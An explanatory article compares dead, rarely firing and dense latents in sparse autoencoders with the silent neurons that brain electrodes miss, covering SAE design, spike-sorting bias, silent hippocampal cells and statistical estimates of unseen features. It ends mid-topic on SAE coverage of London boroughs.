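# Dead, rarely firing and dense latents in sparse autoencoders, compared with the silent neurons of brain recordings

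## What sparse autoencoders and brain electrodes record

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to re-describe the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts a long, hard-to-interpret list of numbers into a few active units from a very large set. These units are called latents, and researchers look at the text on which a latent fires to try to work out what it represents. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside. Some latents never fire, and some fire so rarely that an ordinary sample of text contains almost no examples, while others fire on a tenth of all text or more. The latents also fail to capture part of the model's activity. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because an electrode in the brain picks up some of the neurons around it and misses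 others, especially the quiet ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces SAEs back to sparse coding, the idea from early neuroscience that the brain represents what it perceives with a few active signals out of many possible ones. Researchers in the 1990s broke natural images down this way and found that the components matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

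### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector for every token, and the numbers in these vectors are called activations. Most current models are transformers, whose layers share a channel called the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector in the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Single coordinates of activation vectors are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the text) than its vectors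 have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap a little, which causes little confusion as long as few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, one would like to recover the directions, and an SAE is an attempt to do so. Let x be an activation vector with n numbers, and let M be the dictionary size, the number of latents, which is much larger than n. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which introduced a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the two halves of an SAE as

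f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. Each latent has its own row in the matrix W_enc, its encoder direction. The product of that row with x, plus the latent's entry in b_enc, gives a single number, the pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero and lets a few through. The lower line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's value by that latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, adds up the results together with a fixed vector b_dec, and arrives at x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

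loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The squared error is smaller when the SAE's output is closer to its input. The penalty S(f) encourages the SAE to use few latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Designers often fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, an SAE with a penalty on the size of its latents could lower its loss without becoming sparser, by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

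SAE designs differ mostly in the activation function σ. *Towards Monosemanticity* uses ReLU, with which a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero, and the penalty is the sum of the latents' values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applies TopK to GPT-4. With TopK, the k latents with the largest pre-activations fire, and no penalty is necessary. With JumpReLU, a latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds its own learned threshold, and the penalty is the number of active latents.

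Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a pre-activation is often slightly above zero when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also makes every genuine activation too small, whereas the threshold removes the weak values and leaves the strong ones unchanged. Whether a latent "fires" on a token therefore depends partly on a design decision, and so do counts of silent or busy latents.

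Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the directions that an SAE learns and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. Earlier papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, mostly use "feature" for both. This makes "a dead feature" sound like a discovery about the language model, when researchers have only observed that a unit of the SAE did not fire.

### A worked example

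In a simple example, a model's activations have two coordinates, and both stay between −5 and 5 on all text. An SAE with four latents and the ReLU function receives the activation x = (3, 2). Its decoder bias b_dec is (0, −3).

| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
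| C | (0, −1) | −10 | −2 − 10 = −12 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| D | (0, 0.5) | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | (0, 1) |

Latent A is active, and it fires on any token whose first coordinate is above 1. Latent B is off here but would fire if the first coordinate fell below −1. Latent C is dead because it fires only when the second coordinate is below −10, which no text produces. Latent D is always on because its pre-activation never drops below 0.5 in the range.

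The reconstruction is 2 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1) + (0, −3) = (2, 1). Subtracting it from x leaves a reconstruction error of (1, 1). *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines this error as the activation minus the SAE's output. The error's squared length is 2, and with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty adds 0.1 · (2 + 4) = 0.6, for a loss of 2.6.

The list of active latents includes A and D but does not show the error, (1, 1). The example is constructed so that the decoder direction of dead latent C points exactly along this error. A value of about 1.41 on C would make the reconstruction exact, but C's encoder never activates it. C's inactivity is therefore not evidence that its direction is missing from the activations.

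For the same model activation, the choice of activation function also affects which latents fire. Under TopK with k = 1, the always-on latent D is the only one kept, so A outputs zero and the error grows to (3, 1). A JumpReLU threshold of 2.5 on A would have the same effect.

The usual measure of error over a whole data set is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the example were (0, 0), this one token would give 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and report in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, which leaves up to 35 per cent that no latent captures.

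### Activation density and the four kinds of latent

Activation density is the fraction of tokens on which a latent is above zero. It doesn't depend on how strongly the latent fires, so a latent that is barely above zero on every token has a density of 1, the same as latent D. The densities of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active on a token, so the mean density is L0 divided by the number of latents. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 33.5 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 are active on a token, which gives a mean density below nine firings per million tokens.

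The typical latent fires much more often in smaller dictionaries. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of SAE, each with an L0 of 32, and finds that the median latent fires on between 0.24 and 1.10 per cent of tokens, depending on the type. Rates that differ this much are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten.

| Activation density | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Category |
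|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁷ | usually none | dead |
| 10⁻⁷ to roughly 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 100 | rarely firing |
| roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ | 100 to 1 million | ordinary |
| above 10⁻¹ | more than 1 million | dense |

The boundaries are conventions, and papers set them differently. Gao and colleagues follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* in calling a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires less than once per 10 million tokens, and they measured frequencies on a sample of about that size, so the two rules are nearly the same. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) counts a latent as alive if it fires anywhere in the evaluation set, so the result depends on how much text the set contains. Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01 per cent as one possible cut-off and advise adapting it to the case.

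That last figure is a thousand times higher than one in 10 million, and some latents have densities between the two. Bricken and colleagues plotted the latent densities of one of their SAEs and found two clusters. They could interpret almost none of the latents in the cluster around 10⁻⁷. The other cluster lay around 10⁻⁵, possibly with a further peak near 10⁻³, and almost all of its latents were interpretable. They describe both judgements as anecdotal. Still, a cut-off of 0.01 per cent would class most of the latents around 10⁻⁵ as dead, although the researchers call this the "high density cluster". There is no agreed boundary between "rarely firing" and "ordinary" latents, and the table's 10⁻⁵ is only a rough mark below which an ordinary sample yields too few examples to study a latent well.

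Papers agree more on what counts as frequent firing. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and *Jumping Ahead* uses the same figure for its "very high frequency" group. Even so, the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. In *Features that Make a Difference*, the SAEs trained with the paper's own gradient-based method have fewer latents in the moderate range above 1 per cent than the SAEs they are compared with, but more above 10 per cent.

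### What an electrode picks up

An extracellular electrode sits between neurons and measures the voltage at its tip. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, divide the signal by frequency. The slow part, the local field potential, reflects the combined input currents of neurons in a region about a millimetre across. The fast part contains spikes from a few cells near the tip, on top of a background from cells farther away. Spikes are the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal.

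How well an electrode picks up a neuron's spikes depends heavily on the distance between them. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reports that a spike measures 0.1 to 1.0 millivolts right beside the cell and, according to measurements in salamander retina and cat cortex, shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 micrometres. Roughly a sixth is left at 50 micrometres, and less than a hundredth at 140. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* uses the same two distances to divide the space around an electrode tip into zones. Up to 50 micrometres, spikes are large enough for researchers to tell one neuron from another. Between 50 and 140 micrometres, they rise above the noise but blur together into a "multiunit" signal, and beyond that they only add to the background. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* supports the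 50-micrometre limit with direct measurements. It describes recordings of the same neuron with a probe and with a fine pipette placed against the cell, so that the experimenters knew when the neuron fired and how far away it was. The probe showed large spikes only for neurons less than 50 micrometres from its nearest contact.

The electrode records one mixed voltage trace, and spike sorting assigns the spikes in it to individual neurons. In the classic procedure described by Rey and colleagues, software first filters the trace to a band of about 300 to 3,000 hertz. It then marks every point where the voltage crosses a threshold, typically three to five times the estimated noise level. A lower threshold catches more small spikes but also admits more noise. The software cuts out two to three milliseconds of signal around each crossing, summarizes the shape in a few numbers, and groups similar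 shapes into clusters. Each well-separated cluster is counted as one neuron, since a cell's spikes have a characteristic shape that depends on its branches and on its distance and orientation to the electrode. Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) write in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* that the task remains hard because the recording changes over time and the electrical fields of neighbouring neurons overlap densely. Their Kilosort programs are the most widely used sorters for Neuropixels, a family of silicon probes with many recording sites, according to *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*.

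A neuron can be missing from the sorted data for several reasons. A silent neuron is alive but fires few or no spikes during the recording. An unrecorded neuron lies near the electrode but never enters the data set, whether or not it fires. Its spikes may be too small, too few to form a cluster, or masked by those of a more active neighbour. Sorted data have no row for such a neuron, whereas an SAE keeps a row for each dead latent but has none for features that may be hidden in its reconstruction error. Researchers in both fields who want to say what a brain or a model represents have to decide whether a gap in the data means that nothing is there.

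## Evidence that electrodes miss quiet neurons

The neurons in electrode data sets are probably more active than the average neuron in the brain, and the bias starts before anyone analyses the data. For decades the usual tool was a single metal microelectrode. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, describe how experimenters moved it slowly through the cortex until they picked up vigorous spiking. A neuron that stayed quiet while the tip passed had little chance of entering the data. Levenstein and Okun also infer that fast-firing neurons are uncommon, because experimenters had to search for them even though hundreds of neurons are within range of the tip at any moment.

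Spike sorting also biases recordings toward active neurons. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, point out that the software needs enough spikes from a neuron to build an accurate template of their shape. A neuron that fires once every 100 seconds, a rate some researchers use as the upper limit for "silent", produces about six spikes in a ten-minute recording and about 108 in three hours, so a long session may reveal a neuron that a short one misses. Researchers can also miss neurons because of the stimuli they choose. Rey and colleagues describe neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that fire very little at baseline and respond only to a few particular stimuli. An experiment that includes none of those stimuli will probably miss the neuron.

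### The missing neurons around the tip

According to Rey and colleagues, about a hundred neurons should lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode tip, close enough for spike sorting, yet researchers who use a single recording channel usually report fewer than ten. The expected number depends on cell density. Siegle and colleagues cite about 90,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre for mouse visual cortex, which would put about 47 of them within that distance, still more than researchers usually report.

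There are several possible reasons why electrodes miss neurons. The electrode may injure cells on its way in, and the body of a probe may electrically insulate its contacts from part of the tissue. Many neurons may be healthy and in range but fire too rarely to be noticed. Sorting can also miss neurons. Rey and colleagues had three experts independently sort simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons without knowing the answer. The experts' results were almost perfect with up to about four neurons. With more, they identified at most about eight, and they most often missed the neurons with the lowest firing rates.

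Injury and insulation presumably remove neurons regardless of their firing rate, which would leave a small but fairly representative sample. Low firing rates and the limits of sorting would bias the sample towards active neurons. We can't infer from the number of missing neurons which of these causes is responsible, and they may all contribute.

### Finding neurons by touch

A better test is to look for neurons in a way that does not depend on their firing. In cell-attached (juxtacellular) recording, the experimenter advances a fine glass pipette until its electrical resistance rises, which indicates that the tip is touching a cell.

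Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used this method in awake rats. They recorded from 166 neurons and had enough repetitions to analyse firing rates in 145 of them. They played standard sets of tones, frequency sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds because they wanted to know what a typical neuron does when a given sound occurs. Many earlier experimenters had instead looked for the sound that drove each neuron best.

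Most of the neurons fired at low rates. The median rate without sound was 2.8 spikes a second, and a few very active cells pulled the mean up to 4.9. Some neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds, while others exceeded 50 spikes a second in response to sound. The rates had a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. About 16 per cent of the neurons, 23 cells, produced half of all the spikes.

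The responses to sound were similarly uneven. Hromádka and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly driven if a sound raised its firing rate by more than 20 spikes a second, or one extra spike in a 50-millisecond window. Fewer than 5 per cent of neurons met this threshold at any instant. Half of the neurons showed no significant change in any window, whichever sound the researchers played. Unresponsive cells were often very close to responsive ones, so gross tissue damage is unlikely to be the reason.

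A rough calculation illustrates what would happen to these rates if an electrode missed the slow neurons. It assumes a sharp cut-off at 1 spike a second, which no real recording has. A lognormal distribution with a median of 2.8 and a mean of 4.9 has the parameters

μ = ln 2.8 ≈ 1.03

σ = √(2 · ln(4.9 / 2.8)) ≈ 1.06

The share of neurons that fire below 1 spike a second is then Φ((ln 1 − μ)/σ) = Φ(−0.97) ≈ 0.165, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other figures are calculated from the same μ and σ.

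| Illustration | All neurons | Only neurons above 1 spike a second |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons | 100% | 83.5% |
| Share of spikes | 100% | about 98% |
| Median rate (spikes a second) | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Mean rate (spikes a second) | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The electrode would miss about a sixth of the neurons, and the typical neuron would appear to fire a quarter faster than it does. The total number of spikes would hardly change, because the missed neurons produce only about 2 per cent of them. The curve fits the measurements well enough for this purpose. It implies that 14 or 15 per cent of neurons produce half the spikes, close to the 16 per cent that Hromádka and colleagues found.

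The low end of the distribution is less certain. Hromádka and colleagues included only cells that fired at least once, to exclude glial cells, the brain's non-spiking support cells. Completely silent neurons would therefore be missing even from this data set. Levenstein and Okun discuss a later juxtacellular study by O'Connor and colleagues that did include silent neurons. It recorded 106 cells in the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, and 14 of them fired less than once in 100 seconds. For the remaining cells, Levenstein and Okun found that a gamma distribution, which allows for more slow neurons, fitted better than a lognormal one. They estimate that about 15 per cent of neurons in mouse sensory cortex are silent, meaning that they fire less than once in 100 seconds, while another 25 per cent fire at up to 1 spike a second and 25 per cent at more than 10.

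On those figures, a cut-off at 1 spike a second would lose about 40 per cent of the neurons instead of a sixth. The two studies also differ in species and brain area, so the choice of curve isn't the only reason for the gap. But any estimate of how many neurons an electrode misses depends heavily on the slowest-firing neurons, on which researchers have the least data.

### Dense probes still favour active neurons

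Silicon probes have largely replaced single microelectrodes. Experimenters insert them into the target region without searching for a particular cell, which removes one source of bias, but a neuron must still fire enough spikes to be identified. Levenstein and Okun compared the juxtacellular data from barrel cortex with Neuropixels recordings from mouse visual cortex. The slower-firing half of the neurons produced 4.1 per cent of all spikes in the juxtacellular data and 8.7 per cent in the Neuropixels data, as one would expect if the probes had missed some of the slowest cells. The comparison is inexact because the brain areas and the behaviour of the mice differed.

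Anatomical counts suggest a similar bias. Siegle and colleagues recorded an average of 116 probably excitatory neurons per Neuropixels probe in mouse visual cortex. Assuming the same 50-micrometre range, this yield implies a density of about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, less than half the known density of about 90,000.

Levenstein and Okun argue that the recordings do contain most of the missing neurons. The unsorted multiunit signal typically contains 20 to 50 per cent as many spikes as the sorted data. If there were one missing neuron for every sorted one, and the missing neurons fired like the slower half of the sorted neurons, they would add about 17 per cent to the sorted spikes, so the multiunit signal is large enough to contain them. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows which neurons the unsorted spikes came from.

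Paired recordings with a pipette and a probe offer a more direct check. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* describes recordings of this kind that Marques-Smith and colleagues made in anaesthetized rats with a 384-channel probe. They targeted 43 neurons with the pipette and obtained clear spikes on the probe for only 21. We can't tell from the count alone how many of the other 22 were too far from the probe and how many had spikes that were too small or too few.

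Spike-sorting software also affects which neurons researchers find. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* tested sorting methods on a neuron whose true spike times were available. Two standard ways of summarizing spike shapes either mixed in spikes from other neurons or lost a large share of the neuron's own. *Comparative analysis of spike-sorters in large-scale brainstem recordings* reports that different sorters found different subsets of the same population, though any of them was usable.

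Researchers who relax their selection criteria can find cells that earlier studies rarely reported. In *More than expected*, Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024) recorded from awake monkeys' lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, without optimizing the recordings to isolate single neurons. Of the 303 neurons they obtained, 75 had no mappable receptive field, meaning no identifiable patch of the visual field to which the neuron responded. Most of these 75 responded to the visual stimulus, but at a lower and more sustained rate than the others. Some may have receptive fields that the mapping missed, since the method averages over spikes and works less well when there are few. An experimenter looking for strong, well-localized responses could easily have passed over these cells.

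### Silent cells in the hippocampus

Silent neurons are much more common in parts of the hippocampus than in the sensory cortex. In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues (2016) made juxtacellular recordings in the dentate gyrus, a region that helps the hippocampus process memories, while rats explored an arena or a raised track. Of 190 recordings in the layer that contains the granule cells, the region's main neurons, 163 came from silent cells. They counted a cell as silent if it fired less than once a minute, and all but two of the silent cells never fired.

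The researchers showed that the silent cells were living neurons that could spike, although nothing in the arena made them do so. A subset readily fired when the researchers injected current through the pipette. Others fired a few "end spikes" as the pipette lost contact.

The figure of 86 per cent could be too low or too high. Diamantaki and colleagues often gave up on a silent cell after a short time to look for an active one, and they excluded recordings of a minute or less. They believe the true share of silent cells is higher for this reason. But they also left out some active cells whose identity they could not confirm. The recordings were short, and a neuron that is silent for a minute may still fire every few minutes or in a different place.

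Active and silent granule cells may differ in shape. Diamantaki and colleagues reconstructed the branches of 13 cells and found that the active ones tended to have longer outer branches. A statistical classifier using such measurements correctly labelled 11 of the 13 as active or silent. The sample is too small to rely on, but the result is worth following up.

Other experiments have examined the input that silent cells receive from other neurons. Many cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a certain location, the cell's place field. Their neighbours may be silent throughout the same environment. In *Hippocampal place fields emerge upon single-cell manipulation of excitability during behavior*, Lee, Lin and Lee (2012) raised the voltage of silent CA1 cells slightly, by the same amount wherever the animal was. The cells suddenly began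 to fire in a place field, and the effect was reversible.

The added voltage was the same everywhere, so the information about the animal's location must have come from the cell's inputs. Before the manipulation, however, even the voltage inside the cell had shown no tuning to place, so an experimenter could not have linked the cell to a location by recording either its spikes or its voltage.

*The interplay between somatic and dendritic inhibition* uses a computer model to show how a silent neuron might start to fire. Ten simulated place cells send signals to the branches of one CA1 cell through connections of unequal strength. At first the signals reach the cell body too weakly to make it fire. A uniform current that raises the voltage of the cell body lets them through, and the cell starts to fire where its strongest inputs are active. The cell stays silent if the current is weak and switches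 on abruptly once the current exceeds a certain strength.

Experiments with other methods are partly consistent with this. McKenzie, Huszar and their colleagues used light to raise the voltage of CA1 cells and found that new place fields appeared where the cells already had weak input. They suggest that the stimulation unmasked fields that had been too weak to produce spikes. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*, the experimenters made single CA1 cells fire while the animal stood still. Of 44 stimulated cells, 11 gained a place field at that spot, compared with 2 of 80 when the animal only heard the accompanying sound. The stimulation may have created these fields by strengthening connections, rather than revealing fields that were already there. Neither study was specifically about silent cells.

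It remains unclear why some cells are silent. Heredi, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*, found little sign that silent cells are simply harder to excite, as the result of Lee and colleagues might suggest. Place cells and silent cells had similar electrical properties and similar densities of connections, but the place cells had larger spines, the small outgrowths on which a neuron receives most of its excitatory input. They conclude that changes in the strength of connections are a major cause of the difference. The two results are compatible, because a small increase in voltage can make up for weak inputs whatever made them weak.

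### The dispute over "dark" neurons

In a 2006 paper, Shoham, O'Connor and Segev proposed the name "dark neurons" for cells that fire rarely or only in response to very specific stimuli. Electrodes would have difficulty detecting such cells, just as telescopes cannot see dark matter. According to Levenstein and Okun, the same paper suggested that more than 90 per cent of cortical neurons are silent.

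*The dark matter of the brain*, a 2019 paper by Saak Ovsepian, goes further and claims that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain never fire. Ovsepian suggests that many of them belong to circuits that lost their function during evolution, and that inhibition from other neurons now keeps them quiet. On this view, natural selection has not removed the cells because it cannot act on circuits that don't affect behaviour.

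In *Silent Neurons*, the science blogger Neuroskeptic objects that the experiments behind this claim used very few stimuli. If each stimulus activates two or three neurons out of twelve, five may still not have responded to anything after a handful of stimuli, but the next stimulus could activate one of them. Showing that a neuron is permanently silent would require trying every possible stimulus, so Neuroskeptic places the burden of proof on those who claim that such neurons exist.

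The objection is a good one, and one of Ovsepian's examples also does not match its source. Ovsepian cites Hromádka and colleagues for the statement that fewer than 10 per cent of neurons in the rat auditory cortex fire in response to sound. In that study, about 10 per cent of neurons significantly increased their firing in any one 50-millisecond window, and half responded to something over the whole experiment. The other half were unresponsive but not silent, since every neuron in the sample fired at least once. The median rate without any sound was 2.8 spikes a second.

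Levenstein and Okun call the dark matter problem a "non-problem". They think the cortex contains many slow neurons and a modest number of silent ones, and that experimenters missed both because of how they used older electrodes. Their estimate of about 15 per cent silent neurons is far below 90 per cent, and it comes from recordings that did not rely on spikes to find cells. The estimate does not apply to the dentate gyrus, where the large majority of cells were silent while the rats explored. The evidence so far supports widespread low activity, with large differences between regions, but not the idea that most neurons are permanently silent. The hippocampal cells that began to fire after a small change in voltage are a direct reason to doubt that idea.

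### Calcium imaging has different blind spots

Calcium imaging can in principle avoid the electrode's bias. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. Under the microscope they can see every neuron in view that makes the protein, including those that never fire.

Siegle and colleagues examined how electrode recordings distort conclusions about a neural population. They compared 41,578 neurons recorded by imaging with 11,030 recorded by Neuropixels probes, in the same five visual areas of awake mice shown the same images and films. The two methods gave largely the same results for which stimuli neurons preferred. But a larger share of the neurons recorded by probes responded to the stimuli, while the imaged neurons appeared more selective.

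To find the cause, Siegle and colleagues converted the spikes from the probes into simulated calcium signals. This accounted for much of the difference in selectivity, because the calcium signal exaggerates rapid bursts of spikes and barely shows isolated ones. The conversion did not change the share of responsive neurons. The shares from probes and imaging matched only when the researchers discarded the least active imaged neurons, between 61 and 93 per cent depending on the area. Discarding them also made the mismatch in selectivity worse.

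Besides the selection of active cells, sorting errors were probably part of the reason the probes found more responsive neurons. Sorting software sometimes assigns one neuron's spikes to a neighbour, which can then appear to respond to a stimulus when it doesn't. The methods agreed better when Siegle and colleagues kept only the probe neurons with no detectable contamination. Differences in cortical layer, running behaviour and the genetic modification of the mice had little effect.

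Imaging detects quiet neurons but misses many of their spikes. In test recordings where the true spikes were known, the method Siegle and colleagues mainly used detected no event in about 75 per cent of the 100-millisecond intervals that contained spikes. A more permissive method reported false events in 21 per cent of intervals, compared with 8 per cent for this stricter one. The choice of method can also change how selective a neuron appears. One neuron scored 0.91 on a scale of selectivity for the orientation of a pattern with the strict method and 0.45 with the permissive one. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, also found that imaging and electrode recordings gave different results for matched populations in behaving mice, including in how selective single neurons appeared.

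Such differences can change a study's main conclusion. An earlier analysis of the imaging data counted a neuron's response as reliable if it occurred on at least 25 per cent of trials. The largest group of neurons did not respond reliably to any of four types of stimulus, and only about 10 per cent of neurons responded reliably to all four. This suggested that standard models of vision fail to describe many neurons in the mouse visual cortex. When Siegle and colleagues applied the same analysis and threshold to the probe data, about 40 per cent of neurons responded reliably to all four types, and the group without reliable responses was empty. After they raised the threshold to 40 per cent for the probe data alone, the two methods gave very similar results.

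## Inferring rare features from limited data

A latent that never fires in one sample of text may fire in a larger one, just as a silent granule cell may fire in a longer recording. But their silence puts an easily calculated upper limit on how active either can be.

### What silence in a sample rules out

Suppose that a latent fires on any given token with probability p, its activation density. It stays off on that token with probability 1 − p. If the tokens are independent of each other, the probability that it stays off through a whole sample of N tokens is

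P(silent) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation holds when p is small. To find the highest density that is still reasonably compatible with silence, we can set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

e^(−pN) = 0.05

p = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

A latent with a density above 3/N would fire at least once in more than 95 per cent of samples of N tokens. A latent that is dead over 10 million tokens, a common sample size, therefore probably fires on fewer than 3 tokens in 10 million, and it may not fire at all. By the same rule, a neuron that is silent for one minute could have an average rate of up to three spikes a minute.

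Many samples are smaller. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, uses a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens in total. A latent that never fires in that sample could still fire on up to roughly 1 in a million tokens.

A latent below the bound can easily go unnoticed. One with a density of 1 in 10 million has a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

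The problem is worse in real text because tokens are not independent. A latent for an obscure chess opening might fire twenty times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. If its density is still 1 in 10 million but it fires in bursts of 20, a sample of 10 million tokens contains 0.05 bursts on average, and the latent has a 95 per cent chance (e^(−0.05)) of looking dead. For bursts of 20, the upper bound on density rises from 3/N to 60/N.

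| Density | Average firings in 10 million tokens | Chance of looking dead, independent firings | Chance of looking dead, bursts of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 3 in 10 million | 3 | 5% | 86% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | below 0.01% | 61% |
| 6 in 1 million | 60 | practically zero | 5% |

For a fixed number of tokens, short passages from many documents are therefore a better sample than long passages from a few.

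*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, counts a latent as dead if it does not fire in a million samples. Some of these latents still fire occasionally, though far less often than once per million samples. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. A "dead" latent that occasionally fires therefore does not necessarily represent a rare feature.

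### Estimating what a sample has missed

The 3/N bound applies to one latent at a time. For a whole dictionary, we would like to know how much activity the silent latents would show in total in a larger sample. Ecologists have the same problem with species they have not yet caught. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the classic solution to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists now use it to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence to find most of the remaining variants.

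The Good–Turing estimator uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of the sample that these items make up. If 50 of the 1,000 insects in a trap are the only ones of their species there, the next insect has about a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a species not yet in the trap. A plain frequency count would put that chance at zero because it divides all the probability among the items already observed, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out.

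An insect belongs to one species, whereas a token usually activates many latents. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers this case, in which a single observation can show several features. The reasoning is short. A latent with density p fires exactly once in N tokens with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all latents gives the expected number that fire once, and dividing by N gives

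(expected number that fire once) / N = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1) ≈ Σ p(1 − p)^N

Each term on the right is a latent's density multiplied by its chance of staying silent, so the sum is the expected total density of the silent latents.

In a made-up example, 200,000 of an SAE's million latents never fire over 10 million tokens, and 20,000 fire exactly once. The estimated total density of the silent latents is 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.002, or one firing among them every 500 tokens. Their average density is 0.002 / 200,000, or 1 in 100 million. An ecologist would need to know how many species are still missing to calculate this average, but an SAE's silent latents can be counted. Individual densities may be far from the average. If 20,000 of the silent latents had a density of 1 in 10 million, they would account for the whole total, and the other 180,000 could be truly dead.

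Random error is small in samples of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the ordinary estimator, which counts one species per insect, has a worst-case mean squared error of at most 0.618/N. For N = 10 million observations, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.025 percentage points.

A bigger worry is that the estimator assumes independent observations from a source that doesn't change. Bursts violate independence. A latent that fires twenty times in a single document is left out of the count of latents that fired exactly once, so the estimate comes out too low. One remedy is to treat each document as a single observation. The number of latents that fire in exactly one document, divided by the number of documents, then estimates how many new latents the next document will activate. A change of source has no such remedy, because counts from English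 web pages can't be used to estimate how many latents would fire for the first time on Swahili or chess notation.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds a dictionary by dividing a model's activations into regions, adding regions as new activations require them, and stopping when a full batch adds none. The number of regions depends on the text. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary had 89 regions for chat, 54 for maths and 42 for code. The stopping rule can miss rare regions. At layer 4, the code dictionary met the rule after 13,755 activations, and by the 3/N rule, a region that holds 2 in 10,000 activations could be absent from a sample of that size.

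### Concepts that never get a latent

These estimates cover only latents that exist, but an SAE may have no latent for something the model represents. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text on which that latent fired. A human rater then judged whether the concept was the most important part of the explanation. An explanation that mentioned Feynman only as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count.

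Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

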